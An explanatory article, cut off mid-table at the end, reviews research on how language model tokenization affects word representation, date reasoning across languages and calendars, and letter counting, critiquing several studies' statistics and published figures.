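If a model can represent a word in one hidden state, the word may not have to be split into fragments. Kaplan and colleagues turned recovered hidden states into new vocabulary entries for Llama 2 and briefly trained only those entries. This shortened tokenized texts by 10.5% to 14.5% and lowered next-token accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. When they instead averaged the embeddings of each word's fragments, accuracy on Arabic text dropped from 53.5% to 21.1%.

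The method works only for words that the model can already reassemble. Kaplan and colleagues recovered about 10,100 of 14,100 words from English Wikipedia, but only 700 of 4,400 Arabic words. Languages like Arabic would benefit most, because tokenizers split their words into more pieces. In *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), Mehta, Subramani and colleagues found that Qwen3 needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language, as for the same content in English.

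Mehta and colleagues also found that models assemble words piece by piece. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into `L` `ay` `la`. They could decode "Lay" at the second fragment in the first layer, and "Layla" at the last fragment in the fifth. They only decoded these intermediate pieces and didn't test whether the model needs them. The finding let them add word parts to the vocabulary as well as whole words, giving two to three times as many new entries. For Hindi, Gujarati and Serbian, this saved more tokens than adding whole words alone, with no further loss of performance. The method worked poorly for languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, probably because the model represents their words less well.

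### Spelling, exact copies and rare strings

A hidden state that represents a word's meaning may not make its form easy to read. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from hidden states. At the last fragment of a word, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, as if the whole word had overwritten its parts. Accuracy did not fall this way at earlier fragments, so the information is still available elsewhere. Peng and colleagues could tell root words from other words in all six models they tested, but could read a word's length in only some of them. Models can still spell many words, though Hiraoka and Inui found that they reconstruct most of the letters in later layers (*Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, 2025).

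Models also seem to copy meanings and exact tokens in different ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues identified one set of attention heads that copies whole words and another that copies individual tokens. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama 2 7B and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. With the same change, Llama 3 8B rewrote a short Python loop in a different but equivalent form. Disabling enough of these heads also made models fail to copy lists of random tokens, which have no meaning to copy instead.

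Rare words cause a similar problem. Kaplan and colleagues never recovered 22.6% of the words that lack their own token, and their classifier mistook "Unitarianism" for a nonword. The model may represent some of these words in a form that the tests missed, but its inner lexicon probably doesn't include every word that people write.

A long number such as 8302080 may never have appeared in a model's training data, so the model is unlikely to have a stored representation of the whole and must work with the groups of digits it receives. This may be why the grouping of digits affects addition so much, even though models cope with badly split words. A date such as 20241205 falls between words and long numbers, because the full string is rare but the year, month and day are familiar.

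## Dates split into fragments

A date without separators, such as 20241205, can end up in tokens that mix the year with the month. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) found that models were less accurate where their tokenizers fragmented dates more, and concluded that tokenization is a bottleneck for reasoning about time. But the evidence is correlational, and most of the correlations have other plausible explanations.

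They took questions from two existing datasets and rewrote the dates in five to ten formats, which gave 6,500 questions in three tasks:

| Task | Example | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a given date | Which team did Omid Namazi play for on 06/10/1990? | 3,000 | 9–53% |
| Recognize the same date in two formats | Are 20251403 and 14 March 2025 the same date? | 1,500 | 88–97% |
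| Add or subtract time | What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025? | 2,000 | 24–65% |

The accuracy figures cover GPT-4o-mini and nine open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the answers and accepted every valid reading of an ambiguous date. In the last example, 5/4/2025 can mean 5 April or 4 May, so both 18 November and 17 December 1997 count as correct.

All the models were good at recognizing the same date in two formats, even one as unusual as 20251403 (year, day, month). They did worst on the first task, which also requires finding a fact about a person or an event, so a wrong answer there doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread the date.

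### Scoring a split

To measure how badly a tokenizer splits a date, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao compare its tokens with a baseline that keeps the year, month and day whole. Their *date fragmentation ratio* is 0 for a perfect match and rises with the damage:

*F* = 0.10 × *S* + 0.10 × *D* + 0.05 × (*N* − *N*<sub>b</sub>) + 0.30 × *θ*

- *S* is 1 if the tokenizer splits the year, month or day, and 0 otherwise.
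- *D* is 1 if the split loses a separator such as a hyphen, and 0 otherwise.
- *N* is the number of tokens, and *N*<sub>b</sub> is the number in the baseline.
- *θ* measures how much the two sets of tokens differ. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. (Formally, it is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of token counts.)

The date 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, has the baseline split `10` `27` `1606`. Llama 3 splits it into `102` `716` `06`, which breaks up the day and the year, so *S* is 1. The string has no separators to lose and both versions have three tokens, so the next two terms are 0. The two versions share no tokens, so *θ* is 1. The ratio is therefore 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.40, which matches the published value.

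The formula doesn't reproduce all the published values for this date, however:

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | `102` `716` `06` | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3 | `1027` `16` `06` | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| OLMo | `10` `27` `16` `06` | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Gemma | `1` `0` `2` `7` `1` `6` `0` `6` | 0.65 | 0.55 |

OLMo's tokens include the whole month and day, so *θ* is 0.42. OLMo also has one extra token, so its ratio should be 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.13 = 0.28. Gemma has five extra tokens and none in common with the baseline, so its ratio should be 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.65. The published 0.55 would be right without the 0.10 penalty for splitting the year, month and day, but Gemma splits all three.

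The ratio also gives Llama 3's split a better score than Gemma's, which is questionable. Each of Gemma's tokens belongs to just one part of the date, so the model only has to join neighboring digits. Llama 3's `102` contains the month and half of the day, and `716` contains the other half of the day and half of the year, so the model has to separate these parts before it can put the date together. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously evaluate the ratio.

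### Old dates and unusual formats

Across six models and four periods, Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 between the fragmentation ratio and accuracy. They list both figures for four of the models. The table shows accuracy, with the average ratio in brackets:

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 49.5% (0.15) | 62.4% (0.14) | 73.6% (0.07) | 43.5% (0.25) |
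| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% (0.29) | 48.8% (0.28) | 50.5% (0.27) | 42.8% (0.30) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% (0.32) | 67.9% (0.31) | 70.5% (0.22) | 58.2% (0.30) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.0% (0.58) | 64.8% (0.55) | 67.2% (0.49) | 55.7% (0.58) |

All four models were most accurate on recent dates, which also had the lowest ratios. But Qwen's tokenizer makes every digit a token, so it splits 1799 and 2015 the same way, and Qwen's accuracy still fell by 8 points for dates before 2000 and by 12 points for dates after 2025. GPT-4o-mini, which groups digits in threes, had drops of 9 and 12 points. Training data is a more likely cause than tokenization, since it contains much more about recent years than about the distant past or the future.

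OLMo fits the fragmentation account better, because both its ratio and its accuracy varied the most. But byte pair encoding creates tokens for strings that are common in text, so a year with its own token usually also appeared often in the model's training data. The correlation can't separate the effect of having a single token from the effect of appearing often.

Comparing models with each other doesn't make the relationship clearer. The correlation across the 16 pairs of figures in the table is only about 0.03, so the −0.61 must depend largely on the other two models, Gemma and Phi, for which the study doesn't list accuracy by period. Models also differ in size and training. Qwen2.5 14B has by far the highest ratios in the table but is the second-best model on dates before 2000.

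The underlying figures are also inconsistent. The study describes the accuracies by period as results for the first task, but it reports an overall accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o-mini on that task. That is lower than the model's accuracy for every period, which is impossible if the figures cover the same task. Perhaps the accuracies by period are averages over all three tasks.

The second correlation, −0.42, compares six date formats across six models. All six models did better when the date had separators. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 71.2% on dates such as 27/10/1606 and 61.2% on the same dates without slashes. This is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that fewer fragments help. Llama 3 splits 27/10/1606 into six tokens and 27101606 into only three. The version with slashes still gets the lower ratio (0.21 instead of 0.40 by the formula) because most of its tokens match the baseline.

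Gemma is a better test because it splits the digits the same way with or without separators. It still scored higher with hyphens (58.9%) than without them (47.2%). Separators may help by showing where the day, month and year begin, as well as through familiarity and extra computation.

Some of the scores by format are also doubtful. Of the 36 values, 16 match, to two decimal places, results that the study lists elsewhere, often for another model. For example, Qwen's score for dates such as 1606/10/27 is 73.56%, the same as OLMo's score for dates from 2010 to 2025. This looks like a copying error, so the −0.42 may not be reliable.

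Zheng and colleagues changed how ordinary numbers were split into tokens while keeping the text the same. Bhatia and colleagues didn't run this test on dates. It could, for example, give Llama 3 the date 10271606 as `10` `27` `16` `06` instead of `102` `716` `06`.

### The layer where two dates match

Models can often join word fragments in their early layers, and Bhatia and colleagues looked for a similar process with dates. They gave four Qwen2.5 models pairs of dates in two formats, such as 20150314 and 14/3/2015. After each layer, they used a linear probe to predict whether the two dates were the same from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Half of the pairs matched, so a random guess would be right half the time.

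They call the first layer where the probe reached 80% accuracy the *tokenization compensation point*, because they think the model has made up for the fragmentation by that layer.

| Model | Layers | Dates from 1600–2010 | Dates from 2010–2025 | Dates from 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24 | 12 | never | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 8 | 21 | 8 |
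| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 | 17 | 4 |

For past and future dates, the two larger models reached this point much earlier than the two smaller ones. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that larger models repair fragmented dates faster. But for recent dates, the 7B model needed 17 layers, slightly more than the 1.5B model, and all three models that reached 80% did so about 60% of the way through their layers.

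If fragmentation were the problem, recent dates should be the easiest, because their years are the most familiar. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models need extra layers to recombine the "20" at the start of recent years, which they say the tokenizer splits unevenly. But Qwen splits every year into four single digits, and many of the future years also start with 20.

The way the researchers built the pairs could explain the results more simply. The recent dates span only about 15 years, so two different dates usually share the first two or three digits of the year. The past dates span four centuries. If the researchers picked the two dates in each pair independently, the first two digits of the year differ in about 76% of the non-matching pairs from 1600 to 2010, as with 17 and 19. A probe that detected only this difference would correctly classify all the matching pairs and 76% of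 the others, for 88% accuracy overall. For future dates, it would reach about 92%. For recent dates, where every year starts with 20, it would do no better than chance.

The 7B model could therefore pass the 80% mark at layer 4 after comparing only two digits of each year. By layer 17, it must have compared the dates more closely. The compensation point seems to depend on how different the dates are, so an early compensation point doesn't prove that the model has assembled the whole date.

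Bhatia and colleagues also tried to trace the order in which Llama 3 uses the fragments. When the model is asked whether 03122025 is a valid date, it receives the date as `031`, `220` and `25`. According to their analysis, it activates `25`, then `220`, then `031`, then the answer "yes", all in layers 26 and 27. They contrast this with a person, who would read the year, month and day as units. The method scores many possible orders and picks the highest-scoring one, and the score rewards orders that follow the text or the layers. They didn't validate the method, so the order it finds is tentative.

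### Five languages and three calendars

The same research group extended the work to other languages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026). They translated 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a language of West Africa, and native speakers checked the translations. Each question appeared in four date formats per language, including dates in the Islamic (Hijri) and Chinese lunar calendars, for a total of 15,000 questions.

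They also adjusted the weights in the fragmentation ratio. Five computer science students rated how badly 100 tokenized dates were broken up, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then chose the weights that best predicted these ratings:

*F* = 0.2 × *S* + 0.2 × *D* + 0.1 × (*N* − *N*<sub>b</sub>) + 0.5 × *θ*

The new ratio correlated with the students' ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.81 for the old one. But it measures how broken a date looks to people, which may differ from how hard the date is for a model to read.

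The next table shows how the new ratio correlates with accuracy in each task. The second column gives the amount of text per language in a large collection of web pages. The last column covers how regularly a model represents years, which the researchers call *temporal linearity*.

| Language | Web text | Fragmentation and date arithmetic | Fragmentation and time zones | Fragmentation and order of events | Linearity and overall accuracy |
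|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| German | 66 GB | weak | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | weak | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | −0.54 | −0.29 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | −0.74 | −0.58 | 0.10 |

Fragmentation has almost no connection with accuracy in English, German and Chinese, but a strong one in Hausa and Arabic, at least for date arithmetic. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues suggest that training data in the high-resource languages contains enough fragmented dates for models to learn to join the pieces. The Hausa data may contain too few. Tokenizers can also split month names. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the English "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into `O` `kt` `oba`.

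A correlation of −0.97 is surprisingly strong. It would mean that fragmentation accounts for about 94% of the variation in accuracy (0.97² = 0.94), leaving little to be explained by differences in model size or training. Yet the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3, which share a tokenizer and so split every date the same way, averaged 19.3% and 46.3% accuracy in Hausa. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b splits ordinary Hausa dates much less than Gemma does (0.13 against 0.33), but got only 2.0% of the Hausa questions right.

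These averages cover all three tasks, so they don't directly contradict the result for date arithmetic. The study doesn't list the data points used to calculate the correlation. If each point is an average for one date format, there are only four per language, and four points can easily give a high correlation by chance.

Fragmentation also can't explain why Hausa is harder than English. For dates in the Western calendar, every tokenizer in the study has a lower fragmentation ratio in Hausa than in English. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the average is 0.12 in Hausa and 0.23 in English. Models probably do worse in Hausa mainly because they have seen so little of it, which would affect how well they understand the whole question, including the date.

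Some of the published ratios are questionable too. GPT-5 and gpt-oss use the same tokenizer, but their ratios for English dates are 0.23 and 0.34. GPT-5's values match GPT-4's in every column, so they probably come from the wrong tokenizer. Gemma 3 keeps the month whole and splits the digits identically in "10. Oktober 2034" and "10 October 2034", but the German date has a ratio of 0.50 and the English one 0.75.

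The rarity of a date format may also cause errors. The traditional Japanese calendar counts years from the start of an emperor's era, so 2025 is Reiwa 7. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and even models built for Japanese had trouble calculating with such dates. Its error analysis suggests that this is because these expressions are uncommon in training text and the models' knowledge is tied to the Western calendar. Rare expressions also tend to split into more tokens, so fragmentation could correlate with errors even if the splitting did no harm.

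### Years in a straight line

To measure temporal linearity, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues recorded each model's hidden states for the years 1990 to 2024 in several formats. They then used a linear probe to predict the year from the hidden state. The measure is the probe's *R*², the share of the variation in the years that the prediction accounts for:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average year)

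A value of 1 means that the probe recovers every year exactly, so the years lie in order and at equal distances along a direction in the hidden states, as on a timeline. The model could then add 14 years by moving 14 steps along that direction. In the middle layers of Qwen 3, the researchers found nearly straight lines for English, German and Chinese, but a curved path for Hausa.

Models with higher linearity were more accurate in English and Chinese, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. The correlation was much weaker in Hausa. Linearity for the year generally predicted accuracy better than linearity for the month or day.

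The researchers then put both explanations into one regression, which predicts whether a model answers a question correctly. It covers 285,000 answers (19 models with 15,000 questions each) and allows for the difficulty of each question and the general ability of each model. The coefficients show the effect of an increase of one standard deviation:

| Predictor | English, German and Chinese | Arabic and Hausa |
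|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.009 (not significant) | −0.126 |
| Linearity | 0.087 | weaker predictor than fragmentation |

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues conclude that difficulty reading the parts of a date limits models' accuracy in languages with little training text. In languages with plenty of text, models can read the parts, and their accuracy depends more on how well they represent time.

The regression overstates the evidence because it has far fewer than 285,000 independent comparisons. Fragmentation varies only with the tokenizer, language and date format, and linearity only with the model and language, so thousands of answers share the same values. The low-resource group also contains only Arabic and Hausa. Arabic has nearly 100 times as much web text as Hausa, and is much closer to Chinese in that respect. The researchers call their conclusions about low-resource languages suggestive.

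The regression also does not show that a linear timeline causes good answers, because better training could produce both a more linear timeline and higher accuracy. An experimenter could test for causation by shifting a hidden state along the timeline and checking whether the model's answer moves by the same number of years.

Some of the accuracy scores are also odd. Qwen 3 14B averaged 16.8% across all languages, far below the 4B version's 41.5% and about the same as the 0.6B version. In Chinese, one of its two main languages, the 14B model got 9.7% right and the 4B model got 56.7%. OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B are different models but have identical scores in all five languages.

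The prompts asked for only the final answer, which could explain some of the low scores of Qwen 3 and gpt-oss, since these models normally reason before they answer. Scores like these probably reflect both how well a model followed the instructions and how well it understood dates.

### Date problems with written reasoning

Recent models can solve hard date problems if they are allowed to reason in writing. Han and Liu (2026), in *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes*, gave models 100 dates and asked for the weekday and for the day's position in the traditional Chinese cycle of 60 days. Finding the position in the cycle takes three steps. For 4 October 1941:

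1. The model needs a known starting point. For example, 1 October 1949 was day 1 of a cycle.
2. It counts the days between the two dates, which gives 2,919.
3. It removes complete cycles of 60. Since 2,919 = 48 × 60 + 39, the date falls 39 days before a day 1, which makes it day 22.

The table shows the scores with and without reasoning:

| Model | Weekday, direct | Weekday, reasoning | 60-day cycle, direct | 60-day cycle, reasoning |
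|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 83% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 97% | 4% | 86% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84% | 97% | 4% | 61% |

The tokenizer splits the date in the question the same way whether or not the model reasons. For Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning raised accuracy on the 60-day cycle from 4% to 86%, and to 92% with a higher limit on reasoning length. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, reasoning at a low setting, scored 71% (Haiku), 96% (Sonnet) and 98% (Opus). So the split doesn't prevent a correct answer. It could still contribute to errors when a model answers directly, since the model can't first rewrite the date in a more convenient form, as it can when reasoning.

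The results for Qwen3-32B show that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to reading the date. With reasoning, it got 83% of weekdays right, a task that requires the year, month and day, but only 2% of positions in the 60-day cycle. Han and Liu read the models' reasoning and found that Qwen3-32B never stated a correct starting point. When they supplied one, its score rose to 29%, and most of the remaining failures came from miscounting the days. The two Qwen3.8 models nearly always gave a correct starting point and counted the days correctly.

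Han and Liu wrote their dates with hyphens, as in 1941-10-04. Their results therefore don't cover compact dates such as 19411004, which caused more errors in the 2025 study.

Missing knowledge is also a problem in other date tests. In *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, Wang and Dong (2026) asked models to find the dates that satisfy several conditions at once, such as a certain weekday, month and range of years. GPT-5, using step-by-step reasoning and no tools, solved 84.7% of the puzzles when all the conditions contained explicit dates. It solved 55.3% when some of these dates were replaced by historical events or other facts it had to recall. The puzzles with only explicit dates were easier even though they generally put more digits into the prompt.

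Other errors come from the rules of clocks and calendars. When the clocks go forward in spring, one minute after 1:59 a.m. is 3:00 a.m. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such cases, along with time zones and week numbers, and limits answers to 128 tokens. On its 500 more natural questions, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 57.8%. The much smaller Qwen2.5 7B got 10.2%, but 51.8% when the prompt included eight solved examples. The examples didn't change the question's tokens, so many of the original errors must have had another cause, such as answering in the wrong format.

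Ordinary deadlines are easier. *Time as Structure* (2026) includes chains of legal deadlines in which each date depends on the one before, with awkward starting dates such as 31 January and 29 February. The model has to replace the first date and recalculate all the later ones. A small version of Gemma 4, which splits numbers into single digits, got 97% of the first dates right, 96% of the second and 93% of the third.

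## Counting and locating letters in words

Counting the letters in a word looks like a purer test of tokenization than answering questions about dates, because it requires no knowledge of the calendar. The best-known example is counting the r's in "strawberry". There are three, but even the largest models used to answer two. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into `str` `aw` `berry`. The model receives only the three token IDs, so many people blame tokenization for the mistake, though researchers disagree about whether it is the cause.

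### Adding up the letters in each token

Splitting "strawberry" into `str`, `aw` and `berry` hides its letters, but a model could still learn how many r's each token contains, because a token always stands for the same string. It would then only have to add 1 + 0 + 2.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that this works for any word and any letter of the basic alphabet:

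count of *a* in the word = count of *a* in token 1 + … + count of *a* in token *n*

The vocabulary is finite, so a table with one row per token could store every token's letter counts. The proof shows that a model can count letters exactly without receiving them one by one, but it doesn't show that trained models do this.

Finding a letter's position requires more information than counting letters does: the order of the letters in one token and the length of every token before it. The last r in "strawberry" is the fourth letter of `berry`, and the two tokens before `berry` have 3 + 2 = 5 letters, so it is the ninth letter of the word.

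A model also has to learn the spelling of many words several times, because the same word can be encoded as different tokens. GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry" change with capital letters, a space in front or neighbouring punctuation. Rabe and colleagues list 16 such variants, which together use 22 different tokens. After an apostrophe, for example, the word begins with `'s` `tr`. The word "apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary.

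### Accuracy on four letter tasks

In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) ran the largest test of these skills. They took 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of ordinary text and wrote two kinds of counting question and two kinds of position question. They prompted the models for only the final number, which kept the models from spelling out the word first.

| Model | Count one letter | Count different letters | First position of a letter | Last position of a letter |
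|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Average | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

The strawberry question belongs to the first and easiest task, where some of the high scores may come from guessing. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that usually answers "1" will often be right. Mistral 7B beat the ten times larger Llama 3.3 70B by almost ten points, but Mistral's accuracy dropped steeply as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.53), as would happen if it usually answered "1".

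To see what made a question hard, Uzan and Pinter correlated correct answers with properties of the word and its tokens. These are the averages over the seven models:

| Task | True answer | Word length | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.05 | – |
| Count different letters | −0.23 | −0.38 | −0.14 | – |
| First position | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
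| Last position | 0.07 | −0.19 | −0.04 | −0.15 |

When the models counted one letter, their errors depended mainly on how often that letter occurred and hardly on the number of tokens. In the position tasks, they made more errors when the letter was inside a longer token. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the length of that token was the best predictor, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. Uzan and Pinter conclude that long tokens obscure where a letter is.

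This is plausible, since a long token has more letters whose order the model must learn. But long tokens also tend to occur in long words, and averaged over all the models, the letter's true position or the word's length predicted errors better than token length did. The correlations can't show which of these factors causes the errors.

The near-zero correlation with the number of tokens also doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of counting errors. A model has no direct access to a word's letters, whether the word is one token or three. All seven models use byte pair encoding, so the benchmark has no model that takes individual letters as input to compare them with.

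### Changing how the letters are split

In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) varied how the text was tokenized while keeping the counting task the same. They gave GPT-4o-mini random strings made of two letters, such as a and b, and asked how often one of them occurred. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters into tokens such as `abaa`. The other formats put separators between the letters, and one of these formats gives each letter a token that contains only that letter.

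The table shows accuracy at counting the letter a, with 1,000 strings for each length range. In the reasoning columns, the model was prompted to write down a running count at each step.

| Format | 10–20 letters, direct | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
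| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| One clean token per letter | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

The format mattered much more when the model reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, separating the letters helped with short strings but gained at most four points on long ones. This makes sense if the model has two problems. The first is that it can't count many items in a single forward pass, whatever the tokens are. Written reasoning solves that problem, but the model then has to go through the string letter by letter, which it can do reliably only if it can identify the letters in each token.

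Zhang and colleagues found that all of the model's errors on plain strings were undercounts, and it often answered zero. When each letter had its own clean token, most wrong answers were also too low by one to three.

Even when every letter had its own token, the model counted b more accurately than a, and z more accurately than e. When it used reasoning on strings of 30 to 40 letters, it scored 70.8% for b and 56.1% for a. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a letter's frequency in ordinary text also affects how well the model tracks it.

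The separators also confound the experiment, because they were meant to change only the split but change the text as well. Uzan and Pinter object that the separators add noise, make the input unlike the training data and lengthen it. Some of these changes could hurt the model's performance, and others could help, since more tokens allow more computation and a list marks where each item begins. In the addition experiments, Singh and Strouse controlled for this by putting the same separators in unhelpful places. The four formats here include no equivalent control, such as a format that separates groups of letters instead of single letters.

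In *LLM The Genius Paradox*, Xu and Ma (2024) tested open models on 500 English words, replacing each word's normal tokens with one token per letter and adding no separators. This changed only the tokens, not the text, as Zheng and colleagues later did with numbers. The models counted letters no better, and some did worse. Adding dashes, spaces or commas didn't help consistently either. Xu and Ma conclude that the popular explanation, that tokenization causes these counting errors, is wrong.

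Xu and Ma's test also has a weakness, because the models had rarely seen words split into single letters in training. Yang and colleagues found that models put such words back together in their early layers, so the resulting hidden state may be much the same as with the usual tokens. The test therefore shows only that single letters don't help a model trained on larger tokens. A model trained on single letters might still count better.

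The two experiments also used very different strings. The tokens of ordinary words appear in many contexts in training data, so a model may already have learned their spelling, in which case splitting them adds little. A model is much less likely to have learned which letters are in `abaa`. Results for words and random strings are also hard to compare because their tokens differ in length. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a newer test of letter tasks, tokens averaged 3.17 characters in English inputs and 1.89 in random ones.

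### Counting whole words

Models also miscount when the items are whole words. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. All seven did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each random string had about four times as many tokens as a common word. If splitting items into more tokens caused the errors, the random strings should have been the hardest to count. But they were also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't prove that extra tokens are harmless.

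All the models received identical prompts, and their wrong answers had patterns that are hard to trace to the input. Qwen2.5 32B got every list of ten common words right but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually gave a nearby even number. Llama 3.1 70B mostly gave numbers that were too low.

Part of the strawberry problem may therefore be a general difficulty with counting. This would fit the benchmark's finding that errors increase with the true count, though models may count words in a list differently from letters in a word.

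### What the embeddings contain

To count letters, a model needs information about how its tokens are spelled. In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) tested whether the embeddings contain this information. They trained a small separate model on 32,000 tokens to spell each token from its embedding alone, then tested it on 1,000 others.

The probe correctly spelled 32.9% of the test tokens from the embeddings of GPT-2 and 31.8% from those of RoBERTa, another early language model. It spelled none when random numbers replaced the embeddings. Some of this success came from related words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can guess "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed similar tokens from the training set, the score for GPT-2 fell to about 17%.

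Even this lower figure is surprising for models that never see the letters inside their tokens. They can learn spelling indirectly, because the same letters appear in different tokens when a word has another ending, a capital letter or a typing error. But the embeddings of these old models contained the exact spelling of only a minority of tokens. Hiraoka and Inui's results suggest that later layers may add more spelling information.

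### Known early, lost late

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, April 2026) argues that newer models compute the right count and then discard it. The study tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended just before the number, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", so the model had to answer in one forward pass.

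The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score about 33%. All the models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Versions trained to follow instructions did little better, at around 40%, and the larger models failed in the same ways as the smaller ones.

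Yet the hidden states contained much better information. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to read the count of a particular letter and tested them on words the probes hadn't seen:

| Position of the hidden state | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single token, early layers | above 90% |
| The last token of the word | above 80% in most layers |
| The last token of the prompt, where the model answers | below 80% |

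The figures in the first and last rows come from Qwen2.5 3B. Some information was lost by the end of the prompt, but far more remained than the model's answers reflected, and the count was readable even when the model answered wrongly.

To find where it went missing, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the hidden state after each layer, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. They then subtracted the probability of the correct answer from that of the model's eventual answer. This gap grew mostly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points on average. In Llama 3.2 3B, the increase was about 7 points, and nearly all of it came from the last feed-forward network.

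The researchers call this suppression, but their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence for the encoding. They measured the gap on about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, so the wrong answer had to end up ahead. The gap may open late because the model's answer, right or wrong, is determined late. One result does support active suppression. When the researchers copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen's final layer from a normal prompt into an altered one, the correct answer became less likely. But they didn't switch off the suspected parts to see whether the model would then count correctly.

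A probe can also compute the count itself. If a hidden state records which letters a word contains, a probe trained only on the letter r can learn to extract the number of r's, even if the model never computed it. So the models may have encoded the letters without counting them. Either way, they had at least some information about the letters, and they performed much worse than that information would allow.

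Similarly, Ait Hou and colleagues found that when a model gave the wrong length for a list, a probe could still recover the correct length 85% to 96% of the time.

### Spelling the word first

The simplest remedy is to have the model write out the letters before it counts. Each letter then gets its own token, and the model can keep a running total. GPT-3.5 similarly added numbers better after copying them with commas. Xu and Ma found that GPT-4o counted a letter correctly in 82.4% of words when it answered in its usual way and in nearly 100% with step-by-step reasoning. Models specialized in programming also solved the tasks when asked to write Python code, but often failed when asked the same questions in ordinary language.

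Spelling out a string first helps only if the model can spell it. Models can usually spell English words, but in the experiment with random letters, reasoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on plain strings of 30 to 40 letters from 6.4% to 2.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that even o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, got only about half of the strings that long right.

### Training a model to count letters

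Models can also learn to count letters with their usual tokens. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, gave GPT-4o further training on 7,790 words and the number of r's in each, then tested it on 7,790 others. They repeated this with the letters a and m. The table shows how often each version miscounted:

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
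|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
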